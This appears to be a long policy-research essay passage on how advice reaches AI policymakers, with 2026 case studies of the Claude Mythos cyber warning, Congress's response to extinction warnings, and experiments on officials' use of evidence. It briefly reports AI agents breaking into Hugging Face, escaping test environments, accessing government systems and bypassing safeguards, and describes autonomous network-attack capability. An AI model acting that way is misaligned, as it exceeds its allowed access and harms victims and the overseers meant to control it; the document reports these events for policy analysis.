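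These figures come from people who want to show that ControlAI faces strong opposition, but they are based on public disclosures. They are probably too low, because departments don't publish ministers' informal conversations or meetings with special advisers. They also don't show what the companies asked for. Some meetings must have been about data centres or the health service's software, and ministers are supposed to meet businesses. Even so, a minister who reads a brief on AI risk will often have heard from a developer that week.

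Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear from someone about the risks.

A researcher can't match 37 meetings, but can prepare for the arguments made in them. If the hospital brief recommended that AI companies report attacks within a day, a developer would probably tell the minister that this was unworkable. The author could ask the developer for its objection beforehand and answer it in two sentences of the brief, since the author won't be there to reply when the minister hears it.

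### Relationships and plain writing

In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer (2025) conclude that getting research into policy depends on building relationships. They studied two groups that bring researchers and policymakers together, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative. They dispute the common advice that researchers should "translate" their findings into language policymakers understand, arguing that simpler communication isn't enough.

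Two case studies can't show how much relationships add, since neither group was compared with one that sent out plain summaries but never met anyone. But Ashcraft and colleagues' review also found that personal contacts matter. Their importance would also explain why so few of Purtle's legislators asked for a consultation. The offer was free and came from a university, but most of the legislators had presumably never heard of the person making it.

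A brief may sit unopened without a contact, and the contact still needs a good brief to pass on to the minister's private office. Sobel's support, for example, gave ControlAI a way into Parliament, but he needed the text of a clause to propose.

Relying on relationships also favours people who already have them, and AI companies have more than anyone. Oduro and colleagues therefore recommend existing government schemes that bring researchers into policymaking, which many academics may not know about. Wagstaff, for example, reached Senator Kelly's office through a fellowship.

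## Advising during an AI emergency

Building contacts in government and drafting clauses takes months, and an emergency leaves no time for either. In 2026, two warnings each reached senior people in Washington within days. In April, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. In September, former and current Anthropic staff said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Each opened a policy window, but officials and legislators used the two windows very differently.

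### The warning to the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% of them were still unrepaired. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of technology and finance companies, so that they could secure important systems before others built something similar.

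On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest US banks about Mythos at an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon couldn't attend, though his bank was one of the few companies with access to the model.

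The meeting could happen quickly partly because most of the chief executives were already in Washington, according to Azhar, Méndez and Thomas (2026) in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with US officials before the announcement, so the Treasury presumably had some notice.

Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions. Neither is reported to have ordered anything, but a request from them could be enough. Regulators class every bank the two men summoned as important to the whole financial system. The Fed's examiners know how these banks operate, and regulators already make banks hold capital against losses from cyberattacks. The public evidence that day was a company's account of its own product.

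By Friday the Bank of Canada had met with the country's major lenders about Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". He cited no power that would have let the government require the delay.

### What the outside test added

Later in April, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It first tested the model on short puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

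The institute then tested Mythos on a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded in any. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The test shows that Mythos could take over the network, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed with much precision. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

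The network had no defenders and few security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network, but said it didn't know whether the model would succeed against strong defences. It advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access and keep thorough logs.

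These test results could be more useful to a bank's security chief than Anthropic's announcement, because they showed which systems to worry about first. They came too late for the 7 April meeting, but waiting for them would have made little sense. Asking banks to check their defences takes little effort, and the checks would have been worthwhile even if Mythos had performed poorly on the test.

The estimates also became outdated quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. That report covers a newer version of Mythos, which also completed an industrial simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

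### Five weeks in Congress

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Min's office, describes how members of Congress discussed the subject at a House subcommittee's round table on 16 April. Several worried about Mythos. Others asked about chatbots handling government data, AI-generated pornography and energy use. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. The panellists had brought recommendations, but the discussion covered too many topics for the group to settle on one.

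Narrower classified briefings followed on 23 April, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately told staff of the House Homeland Security Committee what the new models meant for critical infrastructure such as utilities. That same week, committee members watched a demonstration of how models with their safeguards bypassed could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quotes August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, calling what he had seen "very scary" and asking for guardrails.

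On 13 May, Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos. An aide told Government Executive (2026) that the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies, so the agencies could repair flaws before adversaries used them. This conclusion was reasonable, but it was also convenient for Anthropic. An independent tester in the room could have explained how much easier a demonstration can be than a real attack.

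However, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads on civilian cyber defence, reportedly still lacked access to Mythos in late April. The Defense Department couldn't use the model to look for flaws in its own systems because it had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as the Office of Rep. Whitesides pointed out when members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary.

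The most detailed request came on the day of the demonstration, when 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) begins with what they wanted him to do, then gives Anthropic's findings and seven requests. The members proposed a lead agency for each main task and asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45. They signed the letter even though it runs to several dense pages with 13 footnotes.

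Two of those footnotes cite proposals that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published in August 2025, eight months before Mythos. One, *Operation Patchlight*, supports the request to find and fix flaws before adversaries do. The other supports a request to plan secure facilities for running more powerful models. The citations don't prove that the proposals persuaded anyone, but whoever drafted the letter had existing proposals to draw on.

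### The executive order

The White House was already preparing to act. On the day of the letter, Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that disagreements over how aggressive to be, and President Trump's trip to China, had delayed its response. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. He signed an order on 2 June. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the postponed version as broader, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls it nearly identical, so it is unclear how much the calls changed the order.

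The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers some of the same ground as the letter.

| What the 35 members requested | What Trump ordered |
|---|---|
| A plan for handling a flood of newly found flaws, led by CISA | A clearinghouse to check flaws and coordinate repairs, led by the Treasury, within 30 days |
| Early access to models for vetted defenders | A voluntary scheme, within 60 days, in which developers and government choose early users together |
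| Monitoring of sudden jumps in hacking, weapons-related and AI research abilities | A classified process for testing hacking ability only |
| Help for infrastructure operators with few security staff | Guidance within 30 days to ease access to security tools, for example for rural hospitals and community banks |
| A framework for deciding who may see dangerous findings | Confidentiality rules for models that developers share |
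| A list of laws that Congress may need to change | Nothing |

The letter probably did little to cause the overlap, because Trump had planned to sign only eight days after the members sent it. He also ruled out using the scheme to require licences for new models. Developers could choose whether to give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners.

Legislators had trouble finding out what happened next. On 3 June, eight weeks after the bank meeting, a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked Bessent what the Treasury was doing to strengthen the financial sector. In another letter, Senate Democrats requested a national response plan by 1 July and complained that CISA had no confirmed director. In August the White House gave a few companies an outline of the voluntary scheme. It still hadn't published the details in September, when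 more than two dozen advocates asked for them and a nonprofit sued (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

### Four sitting days in September

Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. On Tuesday 8 September, he wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees agreed in public. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks thought it could happen in the next few years.

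These posts reached Congress without an official or staffer turning them into advice. They contained no test results or probabilities. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, and his former colleagues' agreement made him harder to dismiss. But a legislator who believed all of them still had to work out what to require and who should have to do it.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) describes lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage. On Wednesday, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress. Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben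 Gallego wanted a special committee on AI. OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".

The House had four sitting days left before the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting broader regulation.

The Senate offered the best chance for a safety bill. On Thursday 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating it with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Sources said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the senators' motivation. By the next Tuesday, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own existing bill, Solender (2026)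 reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window was "essentially shut". On 29 September they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz, the committee's chair, said the two parties hadn't agreed on the text.

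Some members doubted the warning itself. One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that making such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, mainly so that it could learn the subject and spare the lawmaker's own staff the work. This is one person's reaction, and the Senate talks suggest that the warning moved others. But an adviser who begins by warning of extinction may lose a reader who would have agreed to something smaller.

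By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced models and had passed none, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of tasks models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, it would grow about 32-fold in that time.

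California did enact new laws. Governor Newsom had recently signed bills on independent safety assessment and on registering AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature before Coxon's post, so the post can hardly have caused them. The White House again acted without Congress when a group there, the SI Force, gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before release, which suggests that June's voluntary scheme had become less voluntary.

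### Why the responses differed

The Mythos finding was much more specific. It concerned software flaws, which banks employ people to repair, whereas a claim about extinction could justify a kill switch, a pause or a new committee, and members proposed all of these within days. But specificity isn't always enough to produce a law. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, a definite event with a known victim. Hawley was investigating it in September with 16 questions for OpenAI, but Congress passed no law about that either.

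The people who acted also held different powers. Bessent and Powell needed only to invite the banks, and Trump needed only to sign. Members of Congress needed majorities in both chambers and probably the president's signature. Congress held briefings and wrote letters after Mythos, roughly as it did after Coxon's post. Much of the apparent difference between the two episodes is therefore a difference between the executive branch and Congress.

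In April there were almost seven months left to act before the election, compared with eight weeks in September. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress both times, so party control alone can't explain the difference between April and September. It probably mattered more in September, when action depended on Republican leaders finding time for a vote. Many Democrats were already talking about 2027. They won control of Congress and take over in January, and the September warnings may still contribute to a law.

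These explanations overlap, and two cases can't separate them. A specific finding that required legislation in late September might have failed too.

### The slower response in Westminster

An emergency can also lead to useful advice months later. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) proposes a commission that would report within six months, in time for the new Congress. Her precedent is a task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, when she ran the foundation. Within six months, the task force had a plan for sharing intelligence about terrorism. Agencies began to adopt the plan, and the 9/11 Commission later included it in findings that became law.

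Britain's House of Commons responded at a similar pace. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of its science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She asked him to explain by 18 September what the Hugging Face incident meant for British policy, which incidents companies had to report, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote separately on 16 September. A week later, Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne in five short paragraphs, enclosing a newspaper article and promising to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

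Byrne's committee held a hearing on 13 October, the day after the Commons Library published Rough's review of AI safety. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left. Members put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. Byrne said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that the officials admitted the government hadn't decided how or when to act.

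The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* 36 days after the hearing. The report noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It identified ten gaps, including Britain's lack of a duty to report incidents and of any power to stop a release. The committee concluded that no single law would close them all, and recommended combining targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also acknowledged that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

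If a British minister copied the wording of California's incident reporting law, SB 53, the new rule could miss another incident like the Hugging Face breach. California officials said the breach didn't meet the law's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, so it has until mid-January 2027 to answer this one. It had published no reply by early December. It also owed an answer to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which had called on 14 September for immediate action.

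### The first 48 hours

The following procedure is for an official or outside adviser who has just heard about a dangerous finding. Each step comes from something that helped or went wrong in these cases, but nobody has tested the procedure.

1. In the first two hours, write down what was found, how, and what the source gains by announcing it. In April Anthropic reported test results about a product it sells. In September its staff reported a belief, and Coxon had given up money to do so.

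2. By hour four, list the people who can act without a new law. Bessent and Powell could call in the banks that day. Check that these people can also get hold of the model or the evidence, since CISA and the Defense Department couldn't.

3. Then look at the calendar. Count the sitting days left, which in September would have ruled out most bills at once, and look for meetings that are already taking place. The bank chiefs were in Washington anyway.

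4. Before the end of the first day, ask an independent tester what they can confirm by tomorrow. If the answer is nothing, put that in the brief. Bessent and Powell didn't wait for the AI Security Institute, but its later report gave banks a better idea of which systems were in danger.

5. Search for an existing proposal before writing a new one. The May letter drew on think-tank papers from the previous August, and Congress had dozens of AI bills by mid-September, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

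6. On the second morning, choose a first action that is worth taking even if the warning proves exaggerated. Installing security updates passes this test easily. For a warning about extinction it's harder, but requiring companies to report escapes from test environments would at least show how often they happen.

7. Write one page that opens with the action and the most checkable fact behind it. The Democrat who dismissed Coxon might have read a page about Hugging Face. If extinction is the real reason for the advice, include it, with a probability and the name of someone who disagrees. Leaving it out would mislead the reader about why you are asking.

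8. Telephone the person most likely to object. Trump postponed his order on the day he was due to sign it, reportedly after such people had telephoned him first. Their objections may be good ones, and it is better to hear them while the text can still change.

9. By hour 48, send the brief with the name of whoever must act, a date for their reply and a date for checking the numbers again. The 35 members set deadlines of 30 and 45 days. The AI Security Institute had to revise its estimate of AI's hacking progress within three months, so the date for checking should be a matter of weeks.

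## Testing whether research changes decisions

Nobody has tested the 48-hour procedure, but researchers have run experiments on simpler ways of giving evidence to people in government. Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators about AI policy and measured only whether they clicked a link or signed up for a webinar. Other researchers have recorded what officials later believed, said in public, sponsored or adopted, but on subjects such as tax collection, child welfare and veterans' benefits, not AI.

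### What Brazilian mayors did with research

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). Brazil has thousands of directly elected mayors with real power over local policy, so researchers can compare large groups of them. The National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan membership body, let the researchers work at its conferences.

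The first experiment tested whether local leaders want research findings and believe them. In 2017 and 2018, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of a real study. Officials stated the most they would pay, and the researchers drew a price at random. Anyone whose offer was at least as high as the price paid that price and saw the result, so nobody had a reason to overstate or understate its value. (The price was usually zero, so 80 to 90% of officials saw a result whatever they had offered.)

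On average, officials offered about 45 lottery tickets, and 99% offered something. Based on how many tickets some participants would swap for gift cards, the researchers valued 45 tickets at roughly $36, which is less than 1% of a mayor's monthly wage. Since the officials weren't spending public money, the result doesn't show that a town hall would pay for research out of its budget.

The findings changed officials' beliefs. On average, officials gave about two-thirds of the weight to their earlier estimate and one-third to the study. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations of test scores, and an extra year of high school in Brazil corresponds to about 0.2. An official who had expected 0.4 and then read a study that found 0.1 would typically end up at about 0.3. But 28% of officials didn't change their estimate, and 15% moved in the wrong direction. Some of this may be rounding,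 since officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

The second experiment measured effects on policy. In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors attended a convention in Brasília. The researchers randomly chose 881 of them to invite to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue and did not invite 937 others. The presenter explained how towns can send reminder letters to taxpayers, showed an example, and described trials of such letters, including one in Peru where a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%. Attendees received a short printed brief.

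Interviewers who didn't know which group each mayor was in telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the uninvited group used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21 points, and the true effect could be very small.

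Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so the average effect across everyone invited is about four percentage points, or one extra municipality for every 26 invitations. Someone planning a similar campaign should budget using the four-point figure, because they can't make mayors attend.

Other results make the effect more believable. Tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, gave answers that implied almost the same increase. Their beliefs about reminder letters had also become more accurate, which suggests that the mayors had passed on the information. The session had no effect on an unrelated policy, online procurement.

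The mayors received something close to what Newport recommends, with one clear action, an estimate of its effect and a sample text. The experiment supports giving officials usable advice of this kind, but Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a plain recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. No group received a literature review of the same trials, so the experiment also doesn't show that a review would have failed.

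### Why a reminder letter is an easy case

A reminder letter is cheap, needs no new law and brings in money that the mayor can spend. Several trials had already measured its effect, and a town that dislikes the result can stop sending it. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy partly for these reasons, and they warn that officials may be slower to adopt one that is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive.

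Most proposals for reducing AI risk are harder to adopt and evaluate. A law requiring outside tests of new models would need a legislature's approval and would impose costs on companies that can lobby against it. Its effect on the chance of a catastrophe would be hard to measure in an experiment. A minister who prevents a disaster may also never know it, whereas a mayor can see tax receipts rise. The Brazilian result probably applies best to modest measures that an official can already order, such as keeping offline backups of hospital records.

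Even measures that are easy to adopt often go unused. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a new wording for a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff had helped design the trials, and the cities already had the legal and political approvals they needed. They later adopted the tested change in 27% of cases.

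| Feature of the trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New wording did worse than the alternative | 25% |
| New wording did better, but the gap could be luck | 25% |
| New wording did better by a statistically significant amount | 30% |
| The city employee who worked on the trial had left | 19% |
| That employee was still there | 33% |
| The city had not sent this kind of message before | 12% |
| The city already sent a similar message | 67% |

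Whether the city already had a letter to change mattered most, and the strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. When a letter existed, someone was already responsible for sending it and only had to replace the text. Otherwise, someone had to set up a new routine after the trial, and usually nobody did. The researchers didn't randomly assign which cities had existing letters, so other differences between cities could explain part of the gap, but it was about as large when they compared trials within the same city.

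DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city staff what would most help them adopt successful wordings. Staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The researchers reanalyzed the Brazilian data and estimated that the information session had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message.

If this pattern holds for AI policy, advisers should look for an existing process to amend. For example, the form a hospital already fills in after a cyberattack could also ask whether the attackers used AI. A new national reporting scheme would collect better information, but someone would first have to create it. Regulating AI companies is very different from changing a letter, though, and a small amendment may do too little about a serious risk.

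### Briefings, bills and public statements

Legislators can't usually adopt a policy alone, so researchers have measured smaller steps than adoption. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment Zelizer ran while working for a veterans' caucus in a southern US state. He prepared research on 16 real bills and randomly chose four for each of about 75 legislators. Each legislator received a short written report and about 15 minutes of discussion, the same time Newport gives an official to read a brief.

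Legislators cosponsored the bills in their briefings 60% more often than usual. The usual rate was low, so the absolute effect was modest. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that briefing 20 legislators persuaded about one of them to cosponsor. When he repeated the experiment in 2016, he also studied legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. Across both years, for every five legislators the briefings persuaded directly, about three more followed a colleague.

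Legislators who heard about a drafting flaw in one bill became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it, so they weren't just being polite to a visitor. The briefings also widened disagreement, because they persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to. Cosponsoring is a small commitment, too. One of the bills, which would have kept students in military training from running out of scholarship money early, appealed to supporters of the military and of education but failed because it cost too much. Veterans' bills rarely divide the parties, so a briefing on an AI bill that companies oppose might persuade fewer legislators.

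A 2019 trial in Congress, concerning policy on children and families, tested a more elaborate service called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which resembles the rapid-response network in Ashcraft and colleagues' review. The Collaboration's staff ask an office what it is working on, match it with researchers who know the subject, and arrange meetings. Crowley, Scott and colleagues report the trial in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to this service or to a control group that received publicly available research materials.

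Over the next six months, the two groups were equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, but 23% more of the offices with the service introduced at least one bill that mentioned research. This could mean a difference of 23 percentage points or a relative increase of 23%. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill, so if the groups were the same size, the rates were roughly 77% and 54% under the first reading, or 72% and 58% under the second. With fewer than 50 offices in each group, the smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

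The measure is also broad. Coders counted bills that cited evidence, but also bills that called for a new study, which a legislator can do without having read any existing ones. Staff who used the service rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but their ratings of its value for making specific policy decisions didn't differ from the control group's. In Weiss's terms, the trial found a change in attitudes to conceptual use but not to instrumental use.

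Some of the same researchers tested a cheaper method on a larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes SCOPE, a programme in which academics email short fact sheets to legislators and their staff. The researchers randomly chose 3,034 state legislators on health committees to be sent up to 75 emails between March 2020 and March 2021. The other 1,016 legislators in the trial were sent none.

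The legislators on the mailing list published 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. They used 67% more technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, but wrote 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. The researchers found the posts by searching for phrases such as "data shows", which can introduce a false claim as easily as a true one. Staffers may have written some of the posts. The trial is good evidence that emails can change how a legislator's office talks, but it didn't measure votes or laws.

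### How officials weigh what they read

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) reports a national survey experiment in which local and state policymakers saw established expert findings on three policy debates. Policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence, both when the findings suited Republicans better and when they suited Democrats. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues) reran the analysis and got nearly identical results, which makes a calculation error unlikely. But the policymakers were answering a survey, so they didn't have to defend their new preferences to voters or colleagues.

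Moving in the right direction isn't the same as moving the right distance. Under the standard statistical rule, a person who reads a new result should update like this:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (new result − old belief).

Here *k*, the weight on the new result, equals *V* / (*V* + *W*), where *V* is the variance of the old belief (a measure of its uncertainty) and *W* is the variance of the new result. Suppose the health secretary thinks the hospital programme would avert 40% of the damage from an attack, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A study then puts the figure at 20%, with the same standard deviation. Both variances are 100, so *k* is one-half and the new belief should be 30%. If the study's standard deviation were 30 points, *W* would be 900, so *k* would be one-tenth and the new belief should be 38%.

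People seem to pay too little attention to how precise a result is. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank offices and workshops, and showed them results from real and hypothetical development programmes. Respondents changed their beliefs almost as if precise and vague results deserved similar weight. They also reacted more to good news about a programme than to bad news. Together, these habits could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the statistical rule would give, with a range of likely values 31% too narrow.

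The Brazilian officials made a similar mistake about precision. Of the childhood studies, one from Colombia was about 11 times as large as one from Jamaica. If precision depends only on sample size, *k* / (1 − *k*) should also have been about 11 times as large for the Colombian study. It was only 1.8 times as large. But Hjort and colleagues found no general preference for good news, so that bias may depend on the audience or how researchers present the results.

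Only about a fifth of Vivalt and Coville's respondents were policymakers, and many had chosen to attend a workshop on evaluating programmes. The policymakers were more confident in their initial beliefs than the researchers, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. Respondents made better use of information about precision when they saw a sample size instead of a confidence interval. A brief could therefore say how many hospitals or test runs a figure is based on, though this experiment didn't test forecasts.

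*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a newer experiment on what makes officials recommend a programme. In November 2025, 1,713 US local government employees saw pairs of hypothetical programmes, with up to 15 facts about each varied at random. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable rather than unfavourable politics added 8.9 points, a low rather than high cost added 5.7, and fitting into existing processes added 5.4.

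The quality of the evidence hardly mattered. A randomised experiment added only 2.2 points compared with reports from a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants even rated the research behind a programme as more trustworthy when the programme had a large effect. Only 0.7% of those invited took part, and 71.5% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so they may not represent local government well.

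Spohn and colleagues also analysed nearly 16,000 research documents and found that they rarely included political context or cost. This supports Newport's complaint that researchers leave out what officials need. But if officials barely notice how good the evidence is, a well-designed brief could make a weak finding as persuasive as a strong one.

The wording of an effect also matters. Participants were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. The hospital programme would cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 15%, which an author could call a 25% reduction or a five-point reduction. The first would probably win more support. Giving both original percentages avoids the problem.

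### Judging a single piece of advice

An evaluator can't test the hospital brief with a randomized trial because there is only one health secretary. To judge whether the brief changed the decision, the evaluator has to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without it. The best time to start is before anyone sends the brief.

Suppose an outside researcher is about to send the brief to the department. The evaluator first asks several people who know the department how likely the health secretary is to fund each option without the brief, then records their answers with the date. Otherwise, everyone involved may later remember the decision as inevitable or credit it to the brief. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), in *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities*, used a ten-minute online survey to collect predictions about their own study. On average, forecasters expected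 cities to adopt 32% of the wordings, close to the actual 27%. But they expected existing letters to raise adoption by only 11 percentage points, when the actual gap was 55. Such predictions may be useful for estimating an overall rate but unreliable for a particular decision.

Next, the evaluator collects drafts, emails and meeting notes and puts them in date order. Political scientists call this *process tracing*. If a draft written before the brief arrived already recommended the full programme, the brief can't have been the source of that idea. Dates ruled out the California report as the origin of SB 53 in the same way. Unusual wording or numbers can also link two documents, especially if the official has copied a mistake.

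Policy drafts are often difficult to obtain. British departments can refuse freedom of information requests about policy that is still being developed, and the US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. An evaluator may need someone inside government to agree beforehand to keep the drafts.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. The evaluator should ask officials how the decision came about before mentioning the brief, because people tend to be too generous about a document when the interviewer is close to its author. The evaluator should also talk to someone who opposed the decision and to someone in the minister's private office. Officials may remember research accurately without having used it. Years after the US city trials, staff who said they remembered the results were right in 14 of 15 cases, but the cities still didn't use most of the wordings.

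The evaluator can then use the evidence in a rough calculation. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% belief that the brief changed the decision. Tuesday's draft recommended only the backups. The brief arrived on Wednesday, and Thursday's draft recommended the full programme and repeated the brief's unusual 12% threshold. The evaluator might expect to find documents like these 60% of the time if the brief had changed the decision and 5% of the time if it hadn't, which makes them 12 times as likely if it had. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. All of these inputs are judgements, but stating them lets a sceptic dispute a particular one.

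An organisation that sends many briefs can also compare the total number of recommendations adopted with its forecasts. If its forecasters gave each of 20 recommendations a 30% chance of adoption without a brief, it should expect about six to be adopted even if the briefs had no effect. The probability of twelve or more being adopted by luck would be about 0.5%, if the decisions are unrelated. The forecasters may also be too pessimistic, so to check this they should predict some decisions on which the organisation sends nothing.

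Counting citations is much easier than testing whether research changed a decision, but much less informative. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, found that people in Congress most often use scientific information to support positions they already hold. An analysis of 25 years of US policy documents, reported by The Journalist's Resource, found very little overlap between the studies that Democrats and Republicans cite. Each party may be looking for research that suits it, though the parties also work on different problems. Citation counts also miss some influence, since an official can copy a paragraph from a brief without citing it.

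For example, House members cited think-tank proposals in their May 2026 letter about Claude Mythos. To learn whether those proposals changed what the members requested, an evaluator would need to read earlier drafts of the letter and interview whoever wrote it.

### A trial of reviews against forecast-led briefs

None of these experiments gave one group of officials a literature review and another a forecast-led brief on the same subject. A trial could do this if many governments faced the same decision, such as whether a US city or county should keep offline backups of its emergency call records in case criminals use AI to break into its network. The trial could recruit from the same 5,613 local governments that Spohn and colleagues sampled from (3,208 cities and 2,405 counties with more than 10,000 inhabitants).

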